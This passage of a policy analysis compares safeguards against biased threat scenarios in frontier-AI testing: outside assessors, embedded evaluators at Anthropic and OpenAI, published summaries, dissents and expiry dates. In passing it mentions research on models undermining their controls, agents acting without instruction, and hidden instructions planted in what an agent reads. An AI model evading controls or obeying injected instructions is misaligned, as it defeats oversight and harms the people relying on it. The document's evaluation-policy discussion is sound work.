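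In October, the Federation of American Scientists published a more detailed proposal, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which criticised Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote it, wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Liu suggests four: a security centre at the non-profit MITRE, the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

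Such a centre would act as an intermediary between developers and the agencies, which would still make the final decisions. Liu bases the idea on FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models. The extra step would take time and money, but the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. They can also recruit from the same pool of candidates as industry more easily than a government office can, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

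The proposal would make technical errors easier to find. An assessor could run the 200-task benchmark, for example, and discover its ten broken tasks before a model received the wrong label. The proposal would do less about official priorities. Liu points out that the centres don't depend on developers' money and have no stake in whether a model is covered. But they do depend on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that often contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract, much as Gujarat's auditors worried about their clients.

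A centre with a different sponsor could disagree more easily. The National AI Laboratory, which the Federation proposed separately, would work for the Commerce Department. But it couldn't add biological scenarios to the classified process as long as the order limits that process to cyber capability.

### Public and private testers

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) examines the choice of testers more generally by comparing nine existing systems of evaluation and auditing. It considers the danger of the product, the sensitivity of the information an auditor must see, and the cost of checking a company's claims.

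They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the evaluations most critical to safety, especially those in which testers see some or all of a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could audit a company's management and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. Public bodies would need extensive access to models and facilities.

Having public bodies run the most sensitive tests is sensible for secrecy and thoroughness, but it gives governments the most influence over the tests whose results their priorities can most bias. Stein and colleagues mainly considered who should run a test, but someone else can write its scenarios. A public body could keep the dangerous details in its own laboratory and still accept scenarios from universities, civil liberties groups and private evaluators, though it would need to publish its reasons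 for rejecting any.

### Testing by more than one government

A second government can help identify missing threat scenarios and correct the weight given to others, because it may have different priorities and has less reason to protect the first government's ministers. China's official list of risks, for instance, overlaps only partly with British and American priorities.

Allies often share intelligence and priorities. CAISI and UK AISI could agree about a Chinese model's hacking capabilities and still both ignore governments that use AI to watch their critics. A joint report is also weaker evidence than two separate ones, because the agencies may resolve their disagreements before publication. They could instead exchange sealed results and publish both.

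A developer has to trust each government with an unreleased model, and each extra test takes staff time. Conner raised the question of whether the US framework allows such sharing.

### Published summaries, dissents and expiry dates

A summary of a secret test can describe the attacker, the comparison group, the threshold and the risks left out without revealing any tasks. Readers could then notice if a scenario is missing, or object when a minister claims more than the test supports. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Yet the US government already publishes limits in a related field. Tech Policy Press notes that its export rules for computer hardware use public measures such as processor speed.

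A right to dissent lets a reviewer attach an objection to the result, so that the decision-maker has to see both. It requires little beyond reviewers who don't fear for their jobs. American intelligence agencies have long recorded dissents in their joint estimates, but the October 2002 estimate on Iraq shows how little this can achieve. It said that Iraq was probably developing small unmanned aircraft to deliver biological weapons. The Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed that this was their main purpose, and the classified text recorded his objection. The public version omitted it, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence. A dissent about an AI test should therefore appear in the public summary too, at least in outline.

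An expiry date requires a developer to reapprove a scenario after, say, 12 months or stop using it. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that certifying a system at one point in time fails when the system keeps changing. Attackers keep changing too. If attempts at some crime double every year, a scenario written two years ago understates them by a factor of four. No experiment seems to have tested expiry dates on threat scenarios, so the case for them rests on this reasoning. One risk is that an official who dislikes a scenario could quietly let it lapse. The developer should have to give a reason for dropping a scenario, and it should keep a few old ones unchanged so that it can compare new models with earlier ones.

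### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could in principle read a developer's threat models, ask where each assumption came from and look for scenarios the developer had dropped, but how much of this they can do depends on their contracts.

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In October, it announced wider access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction.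 This access should let METR examine why Anthropic chose one scenario over another. However, METR can't see legally privileged information, which would probably include a company's discussions with its lawyers about a government demand.

SecureBio's work is closer to misuse scenarios, because it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. But it has the lowest of three levels of access, so its investigation is narrow and it cannot publish without approval. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between confirming that a developer did its own assessment properly and applying independent methods. A reviewer who only confirms the existing work could approve the whole chapter without mentioning an attack that it leaves out.

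OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work mostly concerns alignment, or whether a model does what its developer intends, rather than misuse by people. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that its team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

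Two of the contracts let outsiders question the choice of tests. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the "scope and quality" of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its work. Neither contract covers scenarios about weapons or criminal hacking.

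Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

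These limits matter a great deal for detecting government influence because, if an official asked a developer to drop a scenario, the evidence would most likely be in a message or in someone's memory. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and evaluators of threat models should do the same.

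The companies also choose their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects to relying on vendors that companies select. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports, for example, that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and the Gujarat experiment suggests their concern is justified. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and had to approve its staff.

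### The auditor in the White House accord

Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

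That wording doesn't cover the choice of scenarios. A developer might intend to block help with biological weapons but never consider that a police force could use its model to identify protesters. An auditor who found that the biological filter works would be right to report that the controls operate as intended. The accord also names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, so an auditor will probably start with these official priorities. The words "areas like" allow for other areas but don't require anyone to consider them.

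The accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This limits direct government influence, since officials don't pick who examines the companies. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to require every company to publish its list of scenarios and its reasons for leaving others out.

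### The October guidance on incidents

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI developed them with CISA and an NSA security centre, and members of a NIST consortium commented on them.

The guidance concerns agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. According to the National Law Review (2026), these don't include actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in what an agent reads. The extortionist who uses a model to break into a water utility is therefore outside the guidance's main subject, and none of its ten practices covers the choice of misuse scenarios.

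The guidance could still affect developers' threat scenarios indirectly. It asks developers to do structured risk assessments before training or testing agents, and to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA. Officials may later base scenarios on these reports, which will cover disobedient agents more than misuse because of how the guidance defines an incident. But its advice on evidence would suit threat models well. A developer that keeps tamper-resistant, dated logs of what its agents did could keep the same kind of log of who changed a scenario.

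### A slanted draft of the water-utility test

Suppose an official believes that the developer's new model is dangerous and wants it held back. Before the test, the official sends 12 incident reports and a draft scenario that adds an alarm to the utility's network. Six of the 20 volunteers with the model succeed, but none of those using web search get past the alarm. The uplift is 30 percentage points, above the developer's threshold of 25.

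The provenance record shows that the official added the alarm in the third draft, and that only two of the 12 reports mention one. The official may have found those two reports the most worrying, so this doesn't prove bad faith. But the developer has reason to ask what happens at the other ten utilities.

A rival team, which received the same 12 reports but not the official's draft, has written a scenario without the alarm. Here the uplift is 20 points, as in the original test. The developer had written down beforehand that if two scenarios disagreed, it would weight them by how often their conditions appeared in the reports:

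combined uplift = (2/12 × 30) + (10/12 × 20) ≈ 21.7 points

This result is below the threshold. The official now proposes lowering the threshold from 25 to 20, arguing that water is too important for the larger margin. The dated document shows that this argument, which may be a good one, came after the result. The developer can release the model under the old threshold, publish the official's objection and reconsider the number before it tests the next model. It could also delay the release if it finds the objection serious enough, and readers would know why it changed its mind.

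The same three safeguards would work against an official who wanted the model released and removed the phone code to lower the uplift. They wouldn't show how dangerous the model is. With 20 volunteers in each group, the 95% margin of error on the ten-point difference between the scenarios is about 33 points, so the alarm may have had no effect. The weights are uncertain too, since utilities with alarms probably notice and report more break-ins than others.

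The safeguards would also miss any threat that neither team thought to consider. Both teams wrote about a break-in because the official's reports were about break-ins. Neither draft would consider that the city itself might want to use the model to identify people protesting against their water bills. To catch such omissions, the developer would need a second team with different sources, or a published list of scenarios that outsiders could challenge.

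The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above. "Strong" means that a safeguard directly addresses a distortion, not that it always succeeds.

| Safeguard | Missing scenarios | Wrong likelihood | Wrong severity | Convenient threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Some, if it includes rejected scenarios | Strong | Strong | Some | GAO's review of nuclear plants |
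| Separate writers, testers and judges | Little | Some | Some | Strong | Field experiment on pollution auditors |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Little | Little | Little | Strong | Heart trials before and after 2000 |
| Rival teams | Strong, if their members differ | Some | Some | Little | Experiment on dissent; Team B as a warning |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Little | Unreliable | Unreliable | Little | Three experiments, mixed or negative |
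| Structured expert judgement | Little | Strong, unless experts share a bias | Strong, unless experts share a bias | Little | Experiment with intelligence analysts |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Some | Some | Some | Some | Mostly argument |
| More than one government | Some | Some | Some | Some | Comparison of official priorities |
| Published summary | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Mostly argument |
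| Recorded dissent | Some | Some | Some | Some | The 2002 Iraq estimate as a warning |
| Expiry dates | Some | Strong, for outdated estimates | Some | Little | Argument only |
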